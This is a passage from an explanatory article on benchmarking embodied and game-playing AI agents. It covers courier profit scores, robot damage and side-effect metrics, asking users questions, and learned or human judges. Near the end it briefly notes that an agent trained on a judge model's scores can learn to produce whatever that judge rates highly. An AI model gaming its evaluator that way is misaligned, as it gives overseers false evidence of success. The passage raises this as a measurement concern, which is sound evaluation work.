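E_base is the basic pay, E_rating is the bonus or penalty from customer ratings, and C is what the agent spends.

| Courier | Small cities | Medium cities | Large cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | $63.60 | $51.50 | $55.40 |
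| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $31.30 | $31.20 | $25.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $30.40 | $29.00 | $23.90 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $27.40 | $26.50 | $20.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | $5.40 | $6.30 | −$2.70 |

People earned more than the models mainly by combining orders. Mao and colleagues measure this by adding up the time spent on every delivery, including overlapping ones, and dividing by the length of the shift. People scored 2.90, an average of about three orders under way at once, while no model scored above 0.98. The models often waited for the scooter to charge when they could have been collecting a meal.

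People broke at least one delivery condition on 61% of orders, compared with 62% for Claude. They made more money than Claude because their extra deliveries were worth more than the penalties.

Inexperience explained part of the gap. On one medium-sized map, Claude's profit rose from $31.70 to $44.50 an hour after four hours of practice, during which it wrote itself notes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. The clock stops while a model thinks, which makes the job easier than real courier work.

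Profit is a good way to score competing priorities because it allows any mixture of choices and still gives one number. This works because the designers' payment formula prices everything, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether a cold meal is worse than a late one. A household has no agreed way to weigh a chipped plate against ten minutes of the owner's time, so part of the agent's job is to find out what the owner cares about.

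### Damage and side effects

A test that checks only the final state misses most of what can go wrong along the way. LiveCraft records deaths but doesn't subtract points for them. When playing from the screen, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash died 27 times per survival stage, compared with 8.6 for Claude, but their scores were close, at 27.7 and 30.3.

In BEHAVIOR, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, measured how the two best policies from the 2025 competition handled objects. They changed the q-score in two steps. Their safety score gives credit for a goal condition only if the robot also treated the object properly:

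sQ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

Here N is the number of goal conditions, gᵢ is 1 if condition i holds at the end, and pᵢ is 0 if an object that should stand upright is tilted by more than 30 degrees. The last term, hᵢ, is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled something fragile, electrical or full. Suppose a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. It gets all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the cabinet open. Its q-score is 3/4, while its sQ is 2/4.

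A third score, seQ, adds M conditions for objects that the robot uses but doesn't have to deliver, such as a chopping board:

seQ = (Σ gᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ + Σ sⱼ) / (N + M)

The value of sⱼ is 0 if object j falls or moves more than 10 centimetres. If a robot packing a lunch box meets four of six goals, keeps the box in place and drops the board, its seQ is (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.625.

When Rasouli and colleagues used sQ to score 20 moderately difficult tasks, the 2025 winner's average fell only from 0.256 to 0.239, and the runner-up's fell from 0.192 to 0.173. The drops were small even though the winner averaged nearly one violation per attempt. Most of its violations didn't lower its score, because sQ can only remove credit that the robot has earned, and a robot that drops a plate and never puts it away has earned none. More capable robots earn more credit, so they can lose more under sQ.

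The winner's average seQ score was 0.356, higher than its q-score, because seQ counts objects the robot never touches as successes. A robot that stood still in the lunch-box task would get at least 2/8, or 0.25. A more useful comparison is with 0.395, the score the same runs would have received if no supporting object had fallen or moved too far. Like the q-score, both new scores ignore objects outside the task description.

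#### Measuring harm physically

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach in *OopsieVerse*. They gave the robot and every object a health value that starts at 100. The value falls when the force on an object exceeds what the object can bear. In OmniGibson, it also falls when the object gets too hot, too cold or too wet. They then tested GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, without training it on the tasks.

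| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a cabinet door | 92% | 32% |
| Light firewood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an object into a microwave | 20% | 20% |

The exact percentages depend on damage limits that people set by hand for each object, and a slight knock may count against the robot. A real-robot test suggests the measure still captures something useful. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations made without damage warnings and another on demonstrations with the damaging episodes removed. Each policy made 20 attempts at shelving a cereal box and 20 at pouring water. Across both tasks, the first policy behaved unsafely 15 times and the second 3 times, while they completed about the same number of tasks.

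Simpler measures track contact or force. In *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), success at picking and placing fell by 5–20% once a limit on total collision force applied. In *RoboPRO* (2026), the rate of collisions with objects was 0.03 in tidy scenes and 0.27–0.37 in cluttered ones. Rasouli and colleagues object that contact isn't always harmful, since a robot may have to nudge one jar to reach another. That is a good reason to measure consequences instead, but some bad handling has no consequence in a particular episode. *SafeCasa* (2026) therefore labels an early release as unsafe even when the object lands in the right place.

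#### Asking before acting

A question such as "Is this cake for tonight?" would have prevented the worst mistake in the kitchen example. Agents in LIBERO, ALFRED, ALFWorld, BEHAVIOR-1K and LongAct can't ask questions because they have no action for speaking to a person. If a request is unclear, they can only look around or guess. Rasouli and colleagues recommend that robots resolve ambiguity by talking to users, but they didn't test this.

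To score an agent's questions fairly, a benchmark would need a real or simulated person whose preferences the agent can't see. It would also need a penalty for each question, because otherwise the safest policy would be to ask about every object.

### Who should judge the result?

If nobody can write the success function in advance, a person or a model has to look at the result. Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP to do this, using 640,000 short Minecraft clips paired with what the player was saying. They tested it on four creative tasks, each with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts labelled by people. The measure was

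F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's "success" verdicts that are right and R is the share of real successes that it recognises. The version they used for scoring reached between 97.4% and 100%.

The agreement is excellent, but the tasks were finding a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet, all of which are recognisable at a glance. MineCLIP sees only 16 frames at a time, so we can infer little from this result about whether it could judge a haunted house that took hours to build.

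Half of the attempts in the test were also successes, which makes a judge look more reliable than it would be on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed. If a judge correctly labels 99% of successes and 99% of failures, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, half of its "success" verdicts will be wrong.

Another problem arises when an agent trains on the judge's scores. Fan and colleagues trained agents on the four creative tasks to maximize MineCLIP's scores, then used MineCLIP to measure how often they succeeded. An agent can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, so the final test needs a different judge.

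Human judges can consider things that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but they are slow and don't always agree. Rasouli and colleagues needed eight robotics experts to find the causes of failure in 500 recordings. People are usually better at choosing between two results than at scoring one out of ten, so RoboArena collects preferences. A model can also make these comparisons, and in RobotArena ∞ the model's ranking matched people's. But two judges can agree on a ranking and still disagree about many individual runs.

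Programmed checks also need human review. Ju and colleagues had several AI agents work together to write the MineExplorer scenes and their scoring rules. Human reviewers rejected 22% of the results because of unsuitable scenes, faulty step orders or rules that checked the wrong thing. When a single agent wrote the scenes and rules, reviewers rejected more than half.

The most practical test for the kitchen would probably combine automatic checks with human judgment. A program can check that the fridge is closed and nothing is broken. People who know the host's wishes can then compare two finished kitchens and say which they would rather invite guests into.
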